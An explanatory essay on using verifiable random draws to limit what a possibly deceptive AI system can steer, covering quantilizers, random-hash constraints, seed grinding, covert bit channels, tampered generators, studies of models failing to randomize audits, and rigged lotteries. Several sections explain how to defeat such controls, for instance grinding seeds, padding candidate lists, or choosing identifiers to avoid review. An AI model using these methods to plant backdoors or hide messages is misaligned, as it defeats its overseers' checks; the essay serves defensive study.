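# Verifiable randomness for AI selection procedures

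## Why an AI system's output might be chosen at random

Verifiable randomness is randomness that people who did not produce it can check. Lotteries, military drafts and blockchains all rely on draws whose losers have reason to doubt the result, and cryptographers have spent decades developing ways for them to confirm that chance, not someone's preference, decided it. More recently, several AI safety researchers have proposed using a random draw to choose which answer people use when an AI system can offer many acceptable answers to a request.

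An AI system's output might be chosen at random because a safety check can leave the system free to choose among many acceptable outputs. A check on a piece of software might require that the program pass its tests, run fast enough and contain no flaw a reviewer can find. An enormous number of programs meet that standard, with different libraries, structures, variable names and comments. A system with an aim its developers did not intend can hand over a passing program that serves that aim. Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In their example, a deceptive system recommends sensible experiments to researchers but systematically leaves out whatever they have overlooked. A commenter objected that a decent comparison of two answers would penalize that omission, and that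 the harder case is an answer that scores well on everything anyone can check but also plants something harmful, such as a subtle security hole.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 different candidate outputs that all pass the check, and one has a hidden feature that the system favours. The system would pick that candidate every time, whereas a fair draw would pick it with probability 1/1,000. A fair draw also prevents the system from sending a message through its choice among the candidates, a second route that Pfau and Irving describe. Picking one item out of 1,000 conveys almost ten bits (2^10 is 1,024), so a system that selects its own outputs could pass about 1,000 hidden bits to a later reader over 100 answers.

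All of this assumes that the draw is fair. The operator is whoever runs the draw, which may be a laboratory, an official or an AI system. An auditor is anyone who later checks that the draw followed its published rule.

### Random choice as a limit on optimization

Jessica Taylor proposed the earliest design of this kind, the quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented it as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. No scoring formula covers everything people care about, so such an agent, if told to make money on the stock market, may do it in a way that crashes the market.

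A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as how often a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by score and collects them from the top down until their total probability under D reaches q. Then it draws one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth of D. With q = 1, it copies the person, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches always picking the highest-scoring action that people sometimes take.

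*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma that a q-quantilizer takes any action a with probability at most D(a)/q. Actions below the cut get probability zero. Those above it keep their relative weights, scaled up by 1/q so that the probabilities sum to one. An action that straddles the cut gets the remaining probability, which is never more than its scaled-up weight. Multiplying both sides of the bound by the harm each action does and summing over all actions shows that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that the score leaves out. If people would stumble on a disastrous action once in a million tries, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it at most once in ten thousand, whereas a maximizer takes it every time if it scores best.

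The running example fits this scheme if the 1,000 candidates are the best-scoring 1% of 100,000 equally likely outputs. Provided the operator draws once and keeps the result, the draw raises each candidate's probability from its base of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is exactly the hundredfold increase that the bound allows.

Quantilizing's guarantee limits harm but does not ensure good performance, and it depends on what the score misses. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) splits the true value of an action into the part the score captures and a hidden part. If the hidden part can be very bad but never very good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. Intuitively, any strategy that puts much more weight on some action than the base distribution does loses badly if all the hidden harm sits on that action. If the hidden part can also be very good, this argument fails.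 Ordinary human actions might have a decent average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation retains a guarantee.

Carey also ran experiments in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately faulty score. The trained optimizers gamed the score in all three and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in a task about a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including the only one where the theory gave a guarantee.

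MIRI notes two further limits. A quantilizer's results depend heavily on the base distribution, and quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, ten separate choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions up to 10^10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Taylor's design guards against a bad score but not against an untrustworthy searcher, which Simon Fischer considers in *How to safely use an optimizer*. Fischer imagines an "Oracle", a powerful system that returns excellent solutions to any stated problem but may pick them for a purpose of its own. Let S be the set of all outputs good enough to accept, and let D (no longer the base distribution) be the dangerous outputs in S, which the Oracle would choose for its own ends. Fischer assumes that D is far smaller than S, reasoning that highly optimized outputs must be rare.

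The remedy is to require that the answer lie in a random subset of the possible outputs. The user picks a random hash function h, which assigns each possible output a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only outputs assigned 0. Each output survives with probability 1/m, so the chance that any dangerous output survives is at most |D|/m, while about |S|/m acceptable outputs remain. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous outputs among a trillion acceptable ones, and m is ten million. Then the chance that any dangerous output survives is at most 1 in 10,000, and the Oracle still has around 100,000 acceptable answers to find. Anyone can easily check an answer by computing h for it and seeing whether the result is 0. If m grows until only about one acceptable output survives, the procedure becomes a uniform draw from S, which Fischer identifies as approximately a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution.

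The scheme depends on who picks h, because an Oracle that could influence the choice would look for a function that sends its preferred output to 0. Fischer points out that the choice of m is also a risk. If the Oracle returns nothing, the user will want to lower m and ask again, so a deceptive Oracle could stay silent until m is low enough to let a dangerous answer through. Fischer calls the arrangement a measure of last resort and would prefer that nobody build such an Oracle.

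The writer gwern disputed the assumption that dangerous outputs are rare. In gwern's scenario, a user asks the Oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan uses a database but omits the step of changing its default password, so intruders get in, and within a day the Oracle is circulating on the internet. No one steered the plan towards that result. Software is insecure unless somebody works to secure it, so an ordinary acceptable plan may already be unsafe. Fischer replied that removing the hostile searcher is still extremely useful, because human attackers and accidents are easier to defend against, for instance by keeping the machine off the internet. But Fischer conceded that the method suits only goals for which most acceptable outputs are safe, and thought all such "soft" optimization shared this limit.

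The concession seems right, and it applies to every random draw. Randomness stops anyone from steering the choice, but it doesn't change how many of the candidates are unsafe. If 600 of the 1,000 candidates leave the default password in place, a fair draw picks an unsafe one 60% of the time.

gwern's follow-up is less convincing. It supposed that an Oracle with a single bit of influence left would spend it on choosing the insecure database. As another commenter observed, one remaining bit means a choice between two whole outputs that chance has selected, and the Oracle does not get to decide which feature they differ in.

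### When the free choices run to thousands of bits

Pfau and Irving reject random hash constraints as impractical. Suppose a rule requires a k-bit hash of the output to be all zeros, which is Fischer's condition with m = 2^k. Without a shortcut, a system needs about 2^k attempts to find an output that complies, or about a million for k = 20. But the whitespace, comments and names in a program of several hundred lines may allow thousands of bits of free choice. Removing even 1,000 of those bits with a hash constraint would take about 2^1000 attempts, or roughly 10^301.

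A small k also fails, because the same free choices multiply the dangerous outputs. One hidden vulnerability can appear in 2^1000 differently formatted copies of a program, and a 20-bit hash leaves nearly all of that freedom intact. Fischer's set D is then a small fraction of S but still contains an astronomical number of outputs, and the bound |D|/m depends on that number.

Pfau and Irving propose training for randomness through a game between two AI players. Bob secretly chooses a classifier, a test that flags some outputs as "evil". Alice, who does not know the test, produces an output. Alice wins if the test does not flag it. Bob wins if the test flags it and he can produce an unflagged output that scores about as well. Bob can therefore exploit any habit of Alice's by flagging the outputs she favors. With unlimited computing power and a pass-or-fail score, Bob's best strategy is to flag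 only one passing output, picked at random, and Alice's is to choose evenly among all passing outputs. If there are 1,000 of them, she chooses each with a probability of 0.1%, as in a fair draw.

The safety claim is modest and rests on the assumption that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, as there would be if bad outputs were good ones with a removable flaw. If so, an even spread makes at least half of Alice's outputs good. Existing methods that reward randomness directly have the same ideal solution, but the hope is that the game reaches it faster. If Bob may use only tests that a short prompt can express, Alice need not waste effort on randomizing variable names, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming.

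A commenter thought the idea would fail because if Bob can flag evil outputs, he can also flag nice ones, which would teach an otherwise harmless Alice to misbehave half the time. A defender of the proposal replied that most tests would concern features unrelated to safety, and that the realistic aim is to stop Alice from serving the same hidden goal across many answers. The defender conceded that high-stakes uses, where the total probability of any harmful output must be low, require an assumption that probably fails for backdoors in code. The proposal included no experimental results.

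Drawing from a finite list avoids the computational problem of searching for an output with a special hash. The system writes 1,000 candidates, the check passes them, and a random number picks one. But whoever writes the list can fill it with near-copies of a favourite, so the protection the draw offers depends on how the list was made.

### What a draw needs

Language models are poor at choosing at random, even when no hidden behavior is involved. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models in games such as rock paper scissors and found that training a model to be a well-behaved assistant seems to make it easier for a fixed strategy to beat. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) used matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent fitted to six models' past choices gained between 15.9% and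 56.2% over the payoff it would have received if the models had played perfectly. Giving the models a randomizer cut the gain to 13.7% or less, but it stayed measurably above zero against four of the six. The random number should therefore come from outside the model, and a fixed rule should apply it.

The random number that goes into the rule is called the seed. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short seed into a long stream of numbers that no feasible test can distinguish from truly random ones. The same seed always gives the same stream, so an auditor can rerun a draw.

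A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, or recover an unknown file from its hash unless they can guess the file. (Fischer's proposal needs only a weaker kind of hash function, which spreads outputs evenly.) A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A commitment lets the operator fix a secret before revealing it. The operator joins the secret to a long random string, publishes the hash of the result, and later reveals the secret and the string. Until then the hash reveals nothing about the secret, and afterwards anyone can recompute the hash to check that the operator did not switch the secret.

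In a simple draw, the operator numbers the candidates from 0 to 999, a generator turns the seed into a number, and the rule maps that number to a candidate. The draw should be uniform, meaning that every candidate has the same chance, but a careless rule can fail to achieve this. Suppose the generator supplies a number from 0 to 1,023 and the rule takes the remainder after division by 1,000. Candidates 0 to 23 then have two ways to win and all the others have one, so a favoured candidate placed among the first 24 has nearly twice its fair chance. The draw should also be publicly checkable. An auditor with the candidate list, the seed and the rule must be able to recompute the winner and confirm where the seed came from.

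The seed must also meet two requirements that are easy to confuse. It must be unpredictable, meaning that nobody can know it before a stated time, and unbiasable, meaning that nobody can change its probabilities. Suppose an operator rolls a fair thousand-sided die in private and may secretly reroll it once if the favoured candidate loses. Nobody can predict the result, including the operator, but the draw is biased because the favoured candidate's chance has risen from 0.1% to almost 0.2%. If the seed is instead three digits of pi, starting at a decimal place that the rules fixed years ago, no operator can alter it and any auditor can check it. However, anyone can look up the digits in advance, and an operator who knows the winning number before the list is final can put the favoured candidate in that place.

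## How choosing the seed restores optimization

One secret reroll of the thousand-sided die nearly doubled the favoured candidate's chance. An operator that chooses its own seed can reroll far more often, because a computer needs only a few microseconds to work out which candidate a seed selects. The operator can test a million seeds in seconds and publish the one whose result it likes best. Cryptographers call this grinding, and the term also covers varying anything else to get a different outcome.

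### The arithmetic of extra tries

Suppose a fair draw gives some outcome with probability p, and the operator makes g independent tries. All of them miss the outcome with probability (1 − p)^g, so it comes up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^g. For one favourite among 1,000 candidates, p is 0.001. The operator can reach the favourite 63% of the time with 1,000 tries and over 99.99% of the time with 10,000. Success is far from certain with 1,000 tries because many of them repeat earlier candidates.

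An operator that would accept any of several winners needs fewer tries. If ten of the 1,000 candidates are acceptable, p is 0.01 and 100 tries give a 63% chance of selecting one of them. Padding the list with near-copies of a favourite therefore reduces the tries needed for grinding, and also raises the odds that one of them wins an honest draw. The same formula applies to Fischer's random subsets. If each output survives with probability one in ten million, an Oracle that picks the hash function needs about ten million tries to save its preferred output, and a computer can run these in less than a minute.

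The operator may also have preferences about the whole list. On a preference scale from 0 to 1, a candidate at 0.9 is one the operator prefers to 90% of the others. A single fair draw averages 0.5. The best of g draws falls below a point x only if all of them do, which happens with probability x^g, so the best draw averages g/(g + 1). The winner therefore averages 0.9 with nine draws and 0.99 with 99.

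Selection can be measured in bits. Picking from the top half of a list takes one bit, and picking from the top quarter takes two. An operator that tries g seeds can expect a winner from roughly the top 1/g, which is about log2(g) bits. Each doubling of the number of tries adds one more bit, until the operator can get its favourite candidate. With 1,000 candidates, that takes about ten bits.

Machine-learning developers openly use the same procedure, called best-of-n sampling, when they generate n answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a bound on how far this can move a model from its usual behavior. The shift, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 1,000 tries, that is about 8.5 bits, so log2(g) slightly overstates the grinder's power. The developer knows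 what the score rewards, but when an operator grinds a draw, the score is the operator's own preference, and the auditor may not know that any scoring took place.

The quantilizer's guarantee weakens at a similar pace. Carey's lemma limits the probability of any action a in one draw to D(a)/q. If the operator makes g draws and keeps one, a can be the result only if at least one draw produced it. The union bound, which holds even if the draws are not independent, limits the chance of that to the sum of the chances in the separate draws. The limit therefore rises to g × D(a)/q, and expected harm can reach g/q times that of the base distribution instead of 1/q times. The table applies this to the earlier example of a one-in-a-million disaster, with q = 0.01.

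| Tries (g) | Chance of reaching a 0.1% favourite | Average position of the best draw | Limit on the one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.999 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.9999 | none |

The bound in the last row is 1, which any probability satisfies. Grinding g times in effect replaces q with q/g, which moves the quantilizer back towards a maximizer.

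Grinding also reopens the covert channel that Pfau and Irving wanted to close. A system can attach four hidden bits to an answer by sorting the candidates into 16 groups, one for each four-bit message, and trying seeds until the winner falls in the right group. This takes 16 tries on average, so hiding 400 bits across 100 answers takes about 1,600 tries.

A few extra tries do limited damage, though. By the union bound, a party that can choose between two outcomes can at most double any candidate's chance of being selected. A procedure that allows two or three tries is therefore still useful, but one that doesn't limit the number of tries gives almost no protection against an operator with a computer.

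### Why the published seed looks innocent

An auditor who checks a seed that the operator found by grinding will find nothing wrong with it. The rule turns the seed into the announced winner, and an honest operator would have been as likely to draw that seed as any other. The only evidence of grinding is the discarded seeds, which the operator has no reason to keep.

Statistical tests do not help either. They detect patterns in long runs of numbers, such as too many ones, whereas a draw produces a single winner. The auditor could expand the seed into a long stream and test that, but with a good generator practically every seed yields a stream that passes. If the operator finds a seed that fails, it can discard it and try another.

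A long series of draws reveals the operator's bias only if the auditor sorts the winners by the feature that the operator cares about. Suppose the operator grinds 200 draws from 200 different lists. Its favourite is number 12 in one list and number 803 in the next, so the winning numbers look evenly spread. If one entry in a thousand has the feature, honest draws would select such an entry about once in five such series, whereas an operator making 1,000 tries per draw would select one about 126 times in a single series. An auditor who guessed the feature would therefore have overwhelming evidence, but selection was meant to be random in the first place because nobody knows what the hidden aim might be.

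### What an operator can grind besides the seed

An operator that can't choose the seed can still steer the selection if it controls another decision that affects the outcome. Most simply, it can rerun the draw whenever it dislikes the first winner, by reporting a crash or an incomplete log. A safety check after the draw can have the same effect if reviewers may reject the winner and the operator can sway them, since each rejection leads to another draw.

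The order of the candidates is even easier to exploit. As with the digits of pi, whoever arranges the list after seeing the seed can put the favourite in the winning place without searching.

Adding a dummy candidate is less conspicuous. Suppose the seed yields the number 123,456,789 and the rule takes the remainder after dividing by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the winner is number 789. If the operator adds one candidate to the end of the list, the winner is number 456. Adding a second makes it 369, and adding a third makes it 528. The extra candidates only have to pass the check, even if they have no chance of winning.

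A rule can make such changes harder to plan by hashing the full text of the candidates together with the seed. But the operator can instead use trial and error, changing a comment in one program and recomputing the winner until it gets a result it likes. It has a practically endless supply of tries, because names and whitespace allow thousands of bits of free choice in a program.

The rule itself often leaves details unspecified, such as whether to count candidates from 0 or 1, whether to read the seed from the left or the right, and which of several standard hash functions to use. If ten two-way choices are not settled in advance, the operator has 2^10, or 1,024, ways to draw from the same seed and can defend whichever it picks as reasonable.

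The operator may also be able to cancel a draw after seeing the winner. If it can hold another draw later, each cancellation gives it one more try. Even without a second draw, cancelling benefits the operator whenever it prefers the fallback, such as making the decision itself, to the winner drawn.

Because these freedoms multiply, five plausible seeds, ten possible list lengths and 20 versions of the rule make 1,000 possible draws. Taken alone, none of the three would look like a search to an auditor. The same kind of search threatens the commitments used in audits, the constants in cryptographic standards and the lotteries some blockchains use to choose who adds the next block.

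### Lucky seeds in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have long chosen seeds, mostly without meaning any harm. Training a neural network takes random numbers to set its starting values and shuffle the data, and one seed usually determines them all. An early paper, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021), tested how much a lucky seed can improve results. Picard trained the same small image classifier 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02% but ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. In a second run of 500 seeds, longer training raised the average to 90.70%, but the variation between seeds did not shrink once accuracy had levelled off.

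Picard then adapted three larger pretrained models to ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. For each model, the best and worst of fifty seeds differed by roughly half a percentage point. According to Picard, computer-vision researchers widely regard a half-point improvement on ImageNet as significant, sometimes enough to justify publication at a very selective venue.

Researchers can benefit from a favourable seed without deliberately searching for one. A researcher who adjusts a model, retrains it and keeps the change if the score goes up has also tried a new stream of random numbers. Major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers favour high scores, so the field as a whole effectively runs a scan about as large as Picard's. Picard concluded that many published results were probably overstated, but not that the methods behind them were ineffective.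 The experiments ran on a small budget and the CIFAR-10 models were about as good as those of 2016, so the exact spreads in scores may not carry over to current systems.

Grinding gains an operator a lot only when the best outcomes are far better than the rest. The best of 10,000 seeds beat the average by only 0.8 points, because accuracy varies little from seed to seed. A hidden backdoor, however, is either in the chosen program or not, so an operator that wants one gets the full benefit if grinding finds a seed that selects a program containing it.

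*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) examined 85 language-processing papers and found that more than half used seeds in a risky way. Bethard considers it risky to rely on one fixed seed for the sake of "replicability", or to vary only the seed to produce the scores on which two methods are compared. He does not object to trying several seeds and keeping the best model, which is ordinary tuning. A fixed seed lets others repeat a result but gives them no reason to think the result is typical, and the same is true of a published seed in a draw.

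### Tampering with the generator

An attacker can also leave the seed alone and alter the generator that expands it. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) demonstrates this attack on randomized smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an image will not alter the label a classifier gives it. The method adds random noise to the image thousands of times and counts how often the label stays the same. From that count it computes a certified radius, which is how much the image can change before the label might change. The calculation is valid only if the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

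NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, generates normal noise from random 64-bit integers, and one bit of each integer sets the noise's sign. In the most damaging attack, Dahiya and colleagues fixed that bit so that all the noise was positive. They tested the attack on 500 images and compared radii for those whose predicted label did not change. The radius grew by more than half for 28% of those images, and 81-fold in the worst case. A milder version, which flipped only some of the negative values, still exaggerated the radius 18-fold. The developers of randomized smoothing had found that an attacker who searches out to 1.5 times the true radius has a 17% chance of finding a change that fools the classifier, and a 53% chance at twice the radius.

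A suite of tests for random number generators from NIST, the US standards agency, did not catch the attacks at its default settings. Cruder tampering was easier to notice. When Dahiya and colleagues replaced the normal noise with evenly spread noise, the classifier mislabelled 235 of the 374 images it had previously got right.

An auditor can detect an altered generator by rerunning the selection with the seed and a clean copy of the generator, which will produce different numbers from the ones the operator used. If the operator instead ground the seed, by trying many and keeping a favorable one, the same rerun will confirm the result. Publishing the seed and the rule therefore does not address grinding.

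*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys the main machine-learning libraries and finds that they get their seeds in very different ways. PyTorch usually takes unpredictable bits from the operating system. Keras starts from the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and JAX makes users supply every seed so that they can reproduce their results. TensorFlow Federated, which trains models on data held by many separate users, can take the seed for its privacy-protecting noise from the server's clock. An attacker who knows when the server started to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try, and can remove the noise once they find the right one. Like grinding, this attack searches through seeds, but it does so to discover a predictable seed that someone else chose, whereas grinding exploits a seed that the attacker can bias.

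Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGUARD, a tool that replaces unsafe random functions while a program runs. Its static mode applies fixed policies, such as seeding generators from the operating system, and one pass through the training data took 22 seconds instead of 15. Its dynamic mode runs statistical tests on the numbers as the program uses them, and the same pass took 132 seconds. For training with privacy noise, the tests increased the time per pass from 55 seconds to 571. Running the tests alongside the training and checking only every tenth sequence reduced this to 108 seconds.

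The tool helps protect users from careless or malicious software, but it doesn't protect outsiders from the user, who can rerun the program until it gives the result they want. Fresh seeds from the operating system make this easier, because nothing ties the user to the first run. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) look for hidden messages in a language model's answers by replaying its sampling from a fixed seed. Any such check relies on a seed that the operator could not steer.

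### Asking a model to choose at random

A model told to pick at random without a seed may not do so. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this by giving four models an auditing job. The company policy was to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random regardless of content. Each request arrived separately with a one-sentence summary and usually an identifier, a 128-bit number written in hexadecimal (digits 0 to 9 and a to f). Without the identifier, the models sent none of 384 requests for review.

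The main test used 1,008 requests with ordinary random identifiers. A fair 1% draw would select about ten. GPT-6 Sol selected nine, GPT-6 Luna four, Claude Sonnet 5 two and Gemini 3.8 Flash none. GPT-6 Sol's total was about right, but all nine of its picks came from 19 identifiers. Six of these, read as numbers, were in the lowest 1% of possible values, and GPT-6 Sol picked five of them. The other 13 were identifiers whose last 16 bits were in the lowest 1% of their range, and it picked four of them.

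GPT-6 Sol was given 1,008 new requests and selected 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% and none of the other 990. The pattern in the last 16 bits did not hold on new requests, so only the low-identifier rule looks stable.

Anyone who knew that rule and could choose an identifier could avoid review. In hexadecimal, the lowest 1% of values all begin with 00, 01 or 02, so an identifier that begins with anything else is outside the range. Ezaki and colleagues calculated that if someone sent 300 requests, a true 1% audit would review at least one of them 95% of the time. If the sender's identifiers avoided both patterns, GPT-6 Sol would do so at most 67% of the time, based on the highest review rate compatible with the data. The researchers did not test senders who were trying to evade review.

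Telling the models not to use the identifier or any other field did not solve the problem. When Ezaki and colleagues did this, each model selected none of 96 requests.

Copies of the same model can also make correlated choices. In another task, four calls to one model each decided whether to participate, with a target participation rate of one in three. Even when the instructions told each agent to choose at random and independently of the others, groups in which all four calls saw the same identifier were unanimous 61% of the time for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have produced rates of 18% and 40%. An operator that mixed "random" contributions from four copies of one model could therefore get little more randomness than one copy would provide.

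The details are tentative because the requests were artificial, each study ran only once, and 21 of the 89 predictions that the researchers fixed in advance failed. The exact rules may well differ in deployed systems or later models, but the dependence on identifiers appeared in the participation task in all seven configurations where a model reasoned before answering.

Another approach is to have a model write a random string and calculate its choice from that. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for 1,000 such strings each, 16 characters long and drawn from 95 printable characters. Every model failed a test for even use of the characters, and one, Kimi-K2.5, used only 29 of them. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters.

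They remedy this by having the model write two strings and compare them position by position, recording a 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and a 0 otherwise. If the same characters are overrepresented in both strings, the bias largely cancels out. This method came closer to the intended distribution than two alternatives in 24 of 25 settings.

Using two strings written by the model makes its choices more accurate but not harder to steer. The cancellation depends on the model writing the strings independently, and a model with a preferred outcome has no reason to do that. It could choose both strings to produce that outcome. A model that reasons at length before answering could even try several pairs first, and an auditor who saw only the answer would not see the rejected pairs.

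Models do far better when someone else supplies the random number. Ezaki and colleagues added a field called "random_draw" to 1,008 requests, and each of the four models followed it in 1,004 to 1,008 cases. All four sent for review the six requests whose number was below 0.01, though six cases are too few to show that a model would reliably act on rare draws. The researchers recommend that trusted code generate a fresh number for each decision that the people sending requests can't influence or predict. But an operator that controls that code and chooses its seed can still try many seeds and keep one whose numbers give the results it wants.

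## Lotteries and draft drawings that were not random

A draw can also go wrong even if nobody searches through seeds. The best-documented cases come from public lotteries, because losers complain and courts can demand evidence.

### The draft lottery of December 1969

In 1969 the United States used a lottery to decide the order in which it drafted young men for the Vietnam War. Local draft boards had previously had wide latitude over whom to call, and according to *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020), they drafted poor men and Black men at higher rates. The lottery ranked birthdays instead. On live television, officials drew 366 capsules from a glass bowl, each holding one date of the year. Each date's number was its place in the draw, and men with low numbers were called first.

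Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, reprints an account, confirmed as basically correct by the official in charge, of the preparations. Two officials put the January dates into capsules, placed them in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the February capsules into the empty side, counted them and used the divider to push them in among the January ones. They did the same for each later month, so the January capsules were mixed with others 11 times and the December capsules only once. One official shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Shortly before the drawing, officials poured the capsules into a bowl two feet deep and did not stir them. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

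If the later months had landed near the top, their dates would come out early and get low numbers. Fienberg's monthly averages fit that pattern:

| Month | Average draft number | Month | Average draft number |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
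| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

In a fair draw, each month's average draft number would be close to 183.5, with a standard deviation of about 18. December's average was 62 below the expected value. The monthly averages imply a correlation of about −0.23 between a date's place in the year and its draft number, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the dates were drawn in exactly reverse order. A proper shuffle would produce a correlation that far from zero less than once in 10,000 drawings.

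The Selective Service, the agency that ran the draft, had made much the same mistake in 1940. Officials emptied boxes of about 100 capsules each, roughly in numerical order, into a bowl and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought too short. Two University of Chicago professors pointed out that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would happen by chance less than once in 10^41 drawings. The agency's director acknowledged the problem in his report to the President, so anyone who had read it and watched the loading in 1969 could have predicted trouble. A magazine editor watched that loading, but witnesses add little protection if they don't know what to look for.

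Within two weeks of the drawing, a White House aide had told Henry Kissinger that the dates put into the jar last had come out first. Statisticians made the criticism public in January. They could test a single drawing because it put 366 dates in order, unlike a draw with only one winner.

John Tukey, a Princeton statistician, drafted testimony on the problem for a Senate hearing that seems never to have taken place. He wrote that "randomness does not lie in the appearance of a single result" and that people can judge it only by understanding the process that produced the result. He recommended combining several sources of chance. If two people each toss a coin and the outcome depends on whether the coins match, the result is fair as long as one coin is fair, even if the other has two heads. This works only if neither person can choose how their coin lands after seeing the other's.

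For the draft, Tukey proposed matching dates at random to arbitrary numbers, then matching those numbers at random to the draft order. Officials adopted a simpler plan for the next drawing, in July 1970, and Johnson and colleagues trace part of it to a letter from a graduate student, Jonathan Still. The National Bureau of Standards supplied envelopes containing 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the draft numbers, and someone picked one envelope from each set. Staff loaded the capsules in those orders into two clear cylinders, one for dates and one for numbers. They turned the cylinders for an hour before the drawing, a time they had chosen after trials with black and white capsules. Each date drawn from one cylinder then received the number drawn from the other. Because the capsules were loaded in random order, their order would have been random even if the cylinders had mixed them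 badly. Starr's *Nonrandom Risk* (1997) judges this procedure much improved, if more complicated.

The 1969 draw was not uniform, but nobody was trying to steer it, so a commitment, which guards against steering, would not have helped. A correct program that shuffled the dates from a seed would have given every birthday the same chance. (A computer draw in the US diversity visa lottery later had to be voided because of a programming error.) Men with low numbers would then have wanted to know who chose the seed, and a seed from a source outside the Selective Service would have been a better answer than a commitment by the agency.

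### Weighted balls in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's Daily Number game picked three digits each evening on television, using machines that blew numbered ping-pong balls around with air. In 1980 the host of the broadcast, Nick Perry, and a lottery official, Edward Plevel, set out to rig the game. According to grand jury findings recounted in the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, a colleague of Perry's made duplicate balls and injected a little white paint into all of them except the 4s and 6s. The heavier balls stayed at the bottom of the tank, so each digit had to be a 4 or a 6. That left only eight of the 1,000 possible results, and anyone who bet on all eight was certain to win. Perry's accomplices bought the tickets, and on April 24 the machines produced 666.

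The betting exposed the fraud. The number itself could not, since a fair machine produces 666 as often as any other result. PSP-HEMC, the Pennsylvania State Police museum, records that ticket sales were heavily concentrated on combinations of 4s and 6s, and that bookmakers had heard the game was fixed. The payout also stood out, because the state owed winners $3.5 million that night on a game that typically drew about $1 million a day in bets, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Most state lotteries are clean, but some corruption is seeping in*. A court later sentenced Perry to three to seven years in prison and Plevel to two to seven, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Men who bilked lottery sentenced in Pennsylvania*.

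The lottery had a public witness, a retired person who attended each drawing. The Hustle's *The local TV star who rigged the lottery* reports that she usually helped with a practice drawing at 6:30, about half an hour before the broadcast. That evening, staff took her to a waiting room when she arrived and kept her there until 6:55, while a stagehand swapped the balls and Plevel looked away. She saw the broadcast drawing but missed the swap. A practice drawing with the weighted balls could have exposed the fraud, because a fair machine produces three digits that are all 4s or 6s less than 1% of the time. Weighing the balls would also have exposed it.

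The draw was biased, because the plotters had changed the probabilities. A seed from outside the lottery, turned into three digits by a published rule, would have prevented this particular fraud because the draw would not have used balls. Committing to a seed would not have been enough if the lottery had chosen it, because a party that chooses the whole seed can cheat whether it commits before or after ticket sales. An official who committed before sales would have known the winning number in time to buy tickets. An official who waited until sales closed could have tried different seeds until one gave a number his friends already held tickets for.

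### The programmer who knew the numbers

The Pennsylvania fraud helped persuade lotteries to stop using ping-pong balls for big jackpots. The executive director of the Multi-State Lottery Association explained this change in TribLive's *666 an infamous mark of state lottery fix in 1980*. The Iowa association supplies number-picking computers to lotteries in more than 30 states. One of its employees, Eddie Tipton, who wrote software for those computers and became the association's head of information security, rigged them.

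The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes how Tipton's program worked on three machines that Wisconsin used for its Megabucks game. The machines normally produced random numbers, but a modified file took over when the date was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, the time was after 8 p.m., and the day was a Wednesday or a Saturday, when Megabucks held its drawings. Tipton later pleaded guilty to theft and computer crime in Wisconsin.

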